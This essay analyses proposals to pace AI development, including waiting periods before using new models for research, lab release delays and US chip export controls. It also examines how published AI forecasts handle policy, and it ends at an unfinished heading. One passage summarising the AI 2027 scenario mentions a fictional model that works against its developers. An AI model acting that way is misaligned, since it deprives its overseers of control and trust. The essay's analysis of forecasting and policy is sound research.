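*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work.

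The measure restricts AI labour, so its effect depends on how much of the research AI does. An upper bound is easy to work out. Suppose a model generation takes six months and no work on the next one can begin until the wait is over. A 90-day wait then stretches the cycle to nine months, and the pace falls by a third. For a generation that takes time *T* and a wait of *w*, the pace falls by at most

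*w* / (*T* + *w*).

| Time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 months | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 month | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The true effect is smaller because work continues during the wait. Researchers can still use the previous model, prepare data, test the new model's safety and plan the next training run, though they would have done some of this in those weeks anyway. The company loses only the difference between the new model's help and the old one's. If research goes 20% faster with the new model, three months with the old one produce as much work as two and a half months with the new one. The cycle grows from 6 months to 6.5, and the pace falls by 8%. If research goes twice as fast with the new model, the cycle grows to 7.5 months and the pace falls by 20%.

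A legally required waiting period therefore slows AI progress only a little while AI contributes little to research, but slows it more as AI takes over that research and the time between model generations shrinks. Forecasters who disagree about recursive self-improvement should also disagree about how much this law would slow AI.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar point in favour of a stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In its simulations, compared with the minimum shares for customers and safety, this rule leads to faster progress while capability is low and slower progress once it is high. The public would probably also get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, so officials might notice new abilities sooner.

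To enforce these rules, an auditor would need to decide whether a particular use of a model counts as AI research. If safety work is exempt, the auditor would also need to decide what counts as safety work, and companies would have good reason to label ordinary research that way.

### Release delays and the pauses so far

Anthropic's 30 November announcement combined measures that affect different inputs to AI progress. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. On its own, that reduces revenue but doesn't stop the company's researchers from using a finished model to build the next one. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which temporarily takes help away from its researchers. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones the next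 model itself.

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52), and two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in August, is about half a point. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 alone beat the previous record by five points. If progress is now nearly twice as fast, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, six weeks would be about 3 points.

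Even these small numbers would be correct only if every leading company had stopped, but at least one, Google, kept releasing new models. The company with the best model holds the record on the index, so Anthropic's delay affects a forecast of the record only if Anthropic would have set the next one and no other company does so during the delay. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during the delay, some of which may shorten the eventual training run.

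Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the frontier could still be tiny, since six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead but a small part of the industry's yearly progress. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the pressure of such close competition, in which a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

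Amodei says that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security could later affect the pace of AI in other countries, because it makes models and methods harder to steal.

### Export controls and Chinese companies

The US government has tried for years to slow China's AI companies by restricting their access to American chips, but the companies could still rent them abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals at data centres outside the United States. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s.

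Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents much of its computing power overseas, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. Its next flagship model could slip to around mid-2027. A competitor, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These estimates come from unnamed people close to the companies and are near a worst case, because operators with existing contracts have 90 days to get licences and the government will review requests case by case.

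Chinese companies are also losing access to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its models in suspected distillation campaigns. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious users. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects these restrictions to slow intermediate releases first, because distillation mainly helps with training after pretraining. Less access to chips would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

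The companies are already looking for ways around both restrictions. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

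Barnett thought export controls were unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in methods, because they already have enough hardware for that research. The new threshold is consistent with his view, since it lets a Chinese company rent chips equivalent to almost 750 H100s without a licence. That is not far below what he projects the median innovation will need in 2028. But it is too few to train a flagship model, so the rule could delay China's flagship models while leaving much of its research on methods unaffected.

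American companies have the best models, so delaying Chinese companies only indirectly affects when the world's best model reaches a milestone. It changes how long American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese models were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work closely. The smaller figure is based mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. The larger one is based on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past. The institute then estimated,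 partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives roughly the gap Epoch AI observed, but other combinations would match it too. If Chinese companies got more out of each chip than the institute assumes, distillation would explain less of their success, and losing it would hurt them less. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture. ChinaTalk doubts that companies with few chips find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments, and points out that American companies can copy Chinese methods too. Barnett's finding that many useful methods needed very little computing power gives some support to Moonshot's side.

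A ChinaTalk article suggests that both figures are too low. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months, which may add about two months to the real lead, according to the article. Followers also gain in ways other than distillation, such as buying the same training data months later at a fraction of the price.

The gap between US and Chinese models also changes over time. In July 2026 NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the new restrictions might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

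tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, object to the whole way of putting it. They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down, which depends on how much Chinese capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months is a partial answer. It describes a China cut off from American work while American companies carry on at full speed, and in a real slowdown Chinese companies could still learn from the models that already exist. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would need approximately a year to catch up.

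A partial slowdown would shrink the American lead less. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives American companies a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by about 3.3 months, so they could give up half of their computing power and lose only a quarter of that lead. Delaying releases may not shrink the lead at all. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This argument holds only if distillation and similar methods matter as much as ChinaTalk thinks.

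Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he wants tighter export controls to lengthen it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Officials who think this way would probably use a longer lead to stay further ahead. Some of the ways to lengthen the lead, such as faster recursive self-improvement at home, would also speed AI up.

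### When a slowdown ends

An agreement with China would let policy slow AI for much longer than American rules alone could. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China together pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither cheats. The group thinks American rules alone could gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Semafor likens the plan to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest.

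A long pause can lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends, because chipmakers keep making chips, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and companies can stockpile training data. If *C* and *A* both kept growing through a year's pause at the rates in the first example, the first training run afterwards could in principle use the whole 12-fold increase at once. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" because they could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Its plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

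Companies probably wouldn't recover all the lost time. They learn from each model how to build the next, and if they expected a long pause, they might order fewer chips. But even partial catching up would mean that a pause delays distant milestones less than near ones. Suppose the index normally rises 14 points a year, everyone stops for six months, and progress then runs at 21 points a year until it is back on the old trend. A milestone that was six months away when the pause began arrives four months late, while one that was eighteen months away arrives on time.

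## What do published AI forecasts assume about policy?

A pause can delay one milestone by months without changing the date of a later one, so readers of a forecast need to know whether the forecaster expected any pauses. Some forecasters state what they assumed, but for other forecasts readers have to check the equations or the wording of the question put to respondents.

### As fast as the technology allows

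In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

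The group admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They chose the new rule because they consider such a forecast more informative than one that tries to account for how likely each degree of slowdown is. The difference between an author's older and newer dates may therefore reflect a changed assumption as well as new evidence.

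Kokotajlo's simplest calculation of when an Automated Coder will arrive does not include policy. He estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. A cap on computing power would probably lengthen the doubling time, but the calculation holds it at five months.

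The forecasters then adjust their model's output by judgement and call the results their "all-things-considered" views. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. His reasons include rough input data and unknown factors that the model may leave out, and Eli Lifland's include a possible shortage of training data. The group's condition still applies to these figures, so despite their label they are fixed-policy forecasts in the sense used here.

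Taken strictly, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" also requires that companies not hold back. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay have therefore already broken it, though so far only by weeks.

### Models with no policy response in them

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was for several years the best-known quantitative forecast of advanced AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a *transformative* AI, one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected the efficiency of training methods, the price of computation and the amount that the biggest project would spend, to estimate when someone could afford the training. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. None of her main inputs is a policy variable, so a forecaster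 could account for a law only by adjusting those inputs by hand.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, treats policy as exogenous. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which let AI do more of the tasks that people do. Output grows, and part of it is reinvested in AI. Users can cap large training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research to see how the timing of automation changes, but the model does not adjust these policies as AI becomes more capable.

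In GATE, investment responds to AI progress. An optional add-on makes investors unsure how much computation full automation requires and lets them revise their beliefs as they see which tasks AI has taken over. GATE has no similar add-on for governments. A single benevolent planner makes all the decisions and aims to maximise what people consume over time, which gives it no reason to slow AI out of fear. Epoch AI left for later versions the rules that reserve jobs such as judge or lawyer for humans.

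The 2026 papers on recursive self-improvement analyse feedback in more detail, but all of it is technical or economic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They draw the process as a network of arrows and multiply the strengths of the arrows around each loop. With their rough estimates, the condition is

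1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

where 1 is the return to research effort, 6.5 is the effect of better methods on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *x* is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index. So *x* would have to exceed about 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up from AI after a rise of about 16 points, which works out at 9% a point, and the authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. By this estimate the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

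They draw an arrow from capability to economic output and on to more computing power, but none from capability to public alarm and on to less computing power. Yet their discussion includes a warning that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration "in its tracks", and they cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Their conclusion that an acceleration may be near is about what the technology and the economy would allow.

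*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) finds that a similar acceleration happens only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the computing power needed to run it also falls quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this figure reflects the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. He holds the number of chips and researchers fixed, which resembles a government cap, but he does so because he doubts that computing power could grow much over such a short period.

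Tadepalli mentions policy only in his conclusion, as an option. At his central estimate, a rule that lowered the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. Such a large effect from a small change suggests that the result could depend heavily on whether anyone tries such a rule, which the simulations don't include.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop and names computing power and data as possible limits on it. Its first recommended priority is to find out how far AI research has been automated. This recommendation is not a forecast that anyone will follow it.

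### Past policy inside the data

Trend lines such as METR's project the effects of past policy into the future, as do models that take their growth rates from past data. Tadepalli uses efficiency data from April 2024 to November 2025, which ends before OpenAI's pauses and the American rule on overseas chip rentals. His model therefore assumes that the effects of that period's policies will continue, although he never chose that assumption.

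### Questions about what will actually happen

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict when an event will occur, and the site scores the predictions against the outcome. The questions on general AI set no condition about policy, so forecasters who expect a moratorium should give a later date, and they can expect to lose points if they ignore policies that turn out to matter. In late July 2026, the median forecasts listed on Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Neither question can resolve until a developer publicly announces the system, so a company can delay the resolution date by keeping a finished model to itself.

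The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The published dates come with no stated assumption about policy, but they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

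That condition partly removes policy from the answer. A respondent who thinks a lasting ban might prevent AGI for the rest of the century would count that possibility in the other 20%, so it wouldn't affect her date, though a ban that delayed AGI from 2040 to 2060 would. The condition also makes the headline date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so her unconditional median would be later.

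In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that they gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2047. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Some may have taken this to exclude a government moratorium on AI, while others may have thought only of wars and pandemics. Respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so laws against using AI shouldn't affect their answers. The result therefore probably mixes answers that include some policy responses with answers that leave them out, though it is often quoted as a plain prediction.

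### Policy as part of a story

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario that includes a policy response. A fictional company's newest model appears to be working against its developers, someone leaks the evidence, and the public is outraged. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending they continue because they fear China will overtake them. In the other they slow down and build a system they can check. Policy is endogenous to the scenario, since AI progress causes the political crisis and the committee's choice affects later progress. But the two endings don't show how likely each outcome is, and in both, AI reaches superintelligence within about a year of the decision.

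The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenarios deliberately leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. They do vary what other governments do, since cooperation between countries is one of the six uncertainties behind them. The office gives no probabilities, but it warns that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention". A reader who missed the assumption that the UK government doesn't intervene could mistake that warning for a prediction.

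The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on advanced AI. The centre then discarded combinations it found implausible or less relevant to policymakers. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a national security priority until AI was speeding up its own development. It also says that a public backlash makes a treaty more likely. The centre doesn't quantify these links between policy and capability, but GATE and the models of recursive self-improvement don't include such links at all.

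### Policy as an objection

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. After examining nine objections, including regulation, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI looks easier to regulate than it did a decade earlier, because training takes so much computing power, and that a visible failure could frighten people into action. But they argue that governments restricting AI would give up enormous wealth and possibly military advantage, and that enforcement would require more and more surveillance as training got cheaper. They therefore expect something like nuclear arms control, which has a real effect but is imperfectly enforced, rather than the heavy restrictions that held back nuclear power.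 They add that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers for decades but failed to stop the technology from spreading. The English case is better evidence about whether one country can keep a technology from others than about whether a country can slow its own companies.

They conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth for several decades, but they concede that it could delay AI's economic impact. Their conclusion is therefore not a reason to ignore policy when forecasting whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2031.

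### Why the dates don't line up

| Forecast | What it is about | Headline result | Treatment of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Since August 2026, nobody slows AI |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050, later 2040 | No policy input |
| *GATE* | Automation and economic growth | Depends on settings | User sets caps, taxes and subsidies |
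| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | Not yet, but getting closer | In the discussion only |
| Tadepalli | Software-driven explosion | 49% of simulations | In the conclusion only |
| METR's trend | Time horizon | Doubles about every four months | Past policy carried forward |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | No condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts) | No stated condition |
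| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No "major negative disruption" to science |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | A response in the story, two endings |
| Government Office for Science | AI in 2030 | Five scenarios, no probabilities | No UK intervention |
| Centre for Future Generations | Advanced AI | About ten types of scenario | Treaty and arms race, each yes or no |
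| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth this century | About even odds | One of nine objections |

Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 is about 22 years earlier than the expert panel's forecast of 2050. He assumes no slowdown and the panel doesn't, which could explain some of the gap but almost certainly not all of it, so the gap is not a measure of how long the panel expects governments to hold AI back.

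Halstead thinks an Automated Coder has an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035 if nothing slows AI down. For policy alone to move his median to 2050, he would have to think there was at least a 37.5% chance that policy would delay it until then, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. The AI Futures Project thinks American rules alone could delay AI by about a year, so a delay that long would probably take a lasting international agreement. The panel's published dates don't show that its members think such an agreement is likely.

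The milestones are also very different. An AI could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their own jobs. Changing the definition of a milestone can move its date a long way even when the policy assumption stays the same. Metaculus forecasters put four years between "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they would be able to take over every occupation. The answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, though the two milestones sound similar.

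Forecasters also disagree about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Even within one group, a new method can change a forecast more than many policies would. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

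To isolate the effect of policy, a forecaster has to keep the milestone and technical assumptions the same and change only the policy. The AI Futures Project can now do this for limits on computing power, because its updated model explicitly simulates the leading company's training run. Comparing the model's results with and without a limit gives an estimate of the limit's effect, but the user still has to judge how likely the limit is.

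## When is it right to hold policy fixed?

A forecaster who knows how much a limit would delay AI must still decide whether to include that delay in the published date. The AI Futures Project publishes dates for a world in which nothing slows AI down, much as climate scientists and central banks often make projections under a stated policy. Critics think such forecasts leave out one of the main factors that will determine when advanced AI arrives.

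### The case for leaving politics out

Anyone choosing a policy has to know what would happen without it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Larsen told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Under the plan, development that might otherwise take a year would take "maybe a decade or so".

If those figures are right and a forecaster thinks governments have an even chance of adopting the plan, her all-things-considered average is 5.5 years. A reader who mistook that average for the status quo figure would conclude that the plan gains 4.5 years, when it gains nine. The plan would look even less useful if she thought adoption was more likely.

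Division of labour is another good reason to hold policy fixed. Few people know both how fast training methods are improving and how many Republican senators would vote to override a veto. If forecasters keep the technical and political guesses separate, people who know each subject can check the guess they understand. The forecaster in the earlier example put a milestone at 60% without a slowdown and 20% under strict limits, for 50% overall. If an election persuades her that the chance of strict limits has risen from 25% to 50%, her overall figure drops to 40% without changing her technical estimates. If she publishes those estimates as well as the overall figure, a reader who thinks strict limits have only a 5% chance can work out his own answer, 58%.

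Political guesses about AI can also become outdated. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, so a forecaster who had published a single date that assumed the promise would hold would have made that date unreliable, even if she understood the technology perfectly.

### Matthew Barnett's objection

Cotra's biological-anchors report did not try to model outside events that might halt normal AI research. In 2022, after she had moved her median to about 2040, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued pretraining innovations) asked her how regulation would affect that date. Transformative AI would have to take over many management decisions, and he doubted that voters and officials would let this happen without intervening. Governments had let cars, electricity and computers spread with relatively few rules, but they had tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning. He also pointed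 out that Cotra's own model implied that AI would be easy to restrict, because it treats computing power as the key constraint, and chip factories cost billions and are hard to hide.

He argued that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast conditional on no slowdown will look bad in hindsight because it left out one of the biggest causes of the actual date. But he conceded that such a forecast isn't misleading if the forecaster states the condition upfront.

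That concession removes much of the disagreement. It defends a forecaster who states that she is holding policy fixed, but a newspaper reader who sees only the predicted date can still be misled. Even careful forecasters can forget to state this assumption, as the AI Futures Project did until August 2026.

Others replied to Matthew Barnett that people get used to each new AI ability and then play it down, so they wouldn't demand rules until it was too late. They also pointed out that governments' strong response to Covid had faded quickly. Barnett guessed that restrictions on making a particular technology last longer than pandemic rules do. He wasn't recommending such restrictions, and described himself as pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation.

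He went further in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), criticising stories about AI risk that assume an "inattentive humanity" that does little until disaster strikes. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he saw a "considerable chance" that society would impose what was in practice an indefinite ban. One of his clearest signs that society was paying attention was Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. Public concern was high by late 2026, as he had expected, but American rules hadn't become steadily stricter.

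The error from leaving policy out of a forecast depends on the size of the delay and how far away the milestone is. A 5% chance of a 20-year delay adds a year to the average date but hardly moves the median. A two-year pause would have been a small correction to Cotra's original median of around 2050, which was already uncertain by decades. The same pause would more than double the wait, measured from December 2026, for an Automated Coder otherwise due in mid-2028. Matthew Barnett's objection has therefore become more important as forecasters have moved their dates closer.

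### Observing no slowdown and imposing none

Stating the condition doesn't fully solve the problem, because "conditional on no slowdown" can mean two different things.

A simple example has two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, AI would reach a milestone in three years without a slowdown, but this speed alarms people enough to make the chance of a slowdown 60%. In the slow world, AI would take eight years, and the chance of a slowdown is only 10%. A slowdown would delay the milestone by two years in either world, so the milestone could arrive in three, five, eight or ten years.

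| World | Slowdown? | Probability | Milestone arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | 20% | 3 years |
| Fast | Yes | 30% | 5 years |
| Slow | No | 45% | 8 years |
| Slow | Yes | 5% | 10 years |

Now suppose someone learns that no slowdown came. Only the two "no" rows remain, and the chance that she is in the fast world is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45) ≈ 31%.

It was 50% before she learned this. If nobody slowed AI down, one likely reason is that it wasn't advancing fast enough to frighten anyone.

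Suppose instead that something makes slowdowns impossible from the start. Neither world would then have a slowdown, so the absence of one isn't evidence about how fast AI progress is, and the chance of the fast world stays at 50%.

Statisticians have a notation for this difference:

P(fast | no slowdown) = 31%

P(fast | do(no slowdown)) = 50%

The "do" means that someone sets a variable's value from outside. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely. In Galles and Pearl's *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, the calculation for "do" starts by deleting the arrow that leads to the variable. For AI, that means cutting the arrow from AI progress to policy response and leaving the one from policy to later progress.

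A forecaster asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within four years, conditional on no slowdown, could therefore reasonably answer either 31% or 50%. Without that condition, she would answer 20%, since the milestone is reached in time only in the top row. A fixed-policy forecast gives 50%. A conditional prediction market, in which people bet on the date and get their money back if a slowdown comes, should settle near 31%.

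Confusing the two can even make a policy appear to have the opposite effect. In this example, the milestone takes 5.7 years on average when a slowdown comes and 6.5 years when none does. Someone comparing the averages might conclude that slowdowns speed AI up by nine months, although every slowdown causes a two-year delay. The average is lower with a slowdown because slowdowns happen mostly in the fast world.

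Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same objection to using conditional markets to choose policies. One example is a market on nuclear war if the American president sends the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but also that a president who declared one would probably take other risks. A market on AI milestones conditional on a moratorium would have the same problem, since a president who ordered a moratorium might have seen alarming test results that traders hadn't. One critic replied that such markets can still put the highest price on the best option even if their estimates for unlikely options are wrong. But a legislator who wants to know how many years a cap would gain needs an accurate estimate as well as a correct ranking.

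The two readings differ only when policy responds to AI progress. If a slowdown had the same 35% chance in both worlds, learning that none had happened would leave the probability of the fast world at 50%, so the readings would match.

The same dependence limits the argument from division of labour. In the two-worlds example, the overall chance of a slowdown is 35%. If a political expert supplied only that number, a technical forecaster might multiply her 50% chance of the fast world by the 65% chance of no slowdown and get a 32.5% chance of reaching the milestone within four years. The right answer is 20%, because a slowdown is more likely in the fast world. The two can still work separately if the political expert gives one probability of a slowdown under fast progress and another under slow progress.

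### When the old relationships stop holding

To forecast AI under a stated policy, forecasters rely on relationships they estimated from the past, such as the one between computing power and capability. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explains why those relationships may fail when policy changes. Lucas was writing about large models of the economy. Their builders estimated how people and companies behaved, then used the results to predict what new taxes or a different rate of inflation would do. Lucas objected that people's behaviour had depended on the policy they expected at the time. In simplified form, he wrote the economy as

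*y*(next) = F(*y*, *x*, *θ*(*λ*)),

where *y* is the present state of the economy, *x* is the current policy setting, *λ* is the rule by which the government sets policy, and *θ* describes how people behave. The usual practice was to estimate *θ* once and keep it fixed. If *θ* depends on *λ*, a new rule changes the very numbers that the modeller is relying on. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

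One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A company that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now, so a temporary credit has a stronger immediate effect than a permanent one. A well-known study had treated such credits as permanent. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that companies adjust completely within a year, and thought the 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

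AI companies also plan around the rules they expect. If a government announced a training cap a year in advance, companies might rush to finish their largest runs before it took effect. They might cancel data centres if they thought the cap was permanent, or keep building if they thought the next president would lift it. A modeller who only lowers the computing power in her equations and keeps every other growth rate from 2025 would miss these reactions.

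The Lucas critique applies less to forecasts of AI without a slowdown than to forecasts of AI under a cap. Companies faced few limits on training when they built past models, so a forecaster who assumes no limits stays close to the conditions that produced her data. The critique could still apply to her forecast, because investors may have held back some money for fear of regulation, and a credible promise never to slow AI down could lead them to invest it.

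Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this was evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy. Extrapolating METR's trend could likewise give an accurate forecast of next year's time horizon without helping to predict the effects of a cap.

Adding a government to the model doesn't solve the problem, because a government's past reactions depended on what officials believed at the time, so the way it reacts can change too. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, adds that modelling how policymakers choose can improve forecasts but shifts attention away from what their policies do. An investor might accept that trade-off, but a legislator probably shouldn't, because legislators need to know what their policies would do.

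### Keeping score

Suppose a forecaster predicts a milestone in three years if nobody slows AI down, and governments impose a slowdown in the second year. Nobody can then find out whether she was right. A conditional prediction market would cancel the bets and refund the money in that case. An essay has no such rule, so the forecaster can take credit if the milestone arrives on time and blame policy if it doesn't.

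The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken the AI Futures Project's condition, so the group could easily make such excuses. If nobody has built an Automated Coder by 2030, it could cite those pauses, but they would excuse a miss of only a few weeks or months, not two years.

Even with honest forecasters, the surviving cases give a distorted record. In the two-worlds example, the right fixed-policy forecast is a 50% chance that the milestone arrives within four years. But people can score that forecast only when no slowdown comes, and in those cases the milestone arrives in time only 31% of the time. Over many similar questions, a perfectly accurate forecaster would seem to exaggerate AI progress. Someone who believed in slow progress would look better than he deserved, because slowdowns would often prevent scoring in the cases where he was wrong.

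A forecaster can reduce this problem by defining a slowdown before it happens. She might count only government caps on training, or pauses of more than three months at all the leading companies. She can also say how much extra time each would justify, and make predictions that come due sooner. For instance, evidence for or against Kokotajlo's estimate that the gain in programmers' speed doubles every five months should appear long before mid-2028.

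Publishing an all-things-considered forecast alongside the fixed-policy one also helps, because the former can still be scored if governments slow AI down. But one correct forecast wouldn't show that the forecaster understood the technology. Someone who predicts a milestone for 2032 because he thinks AI progress is slow can be right because progress was fast and governments delayed it.

### Who is asking?

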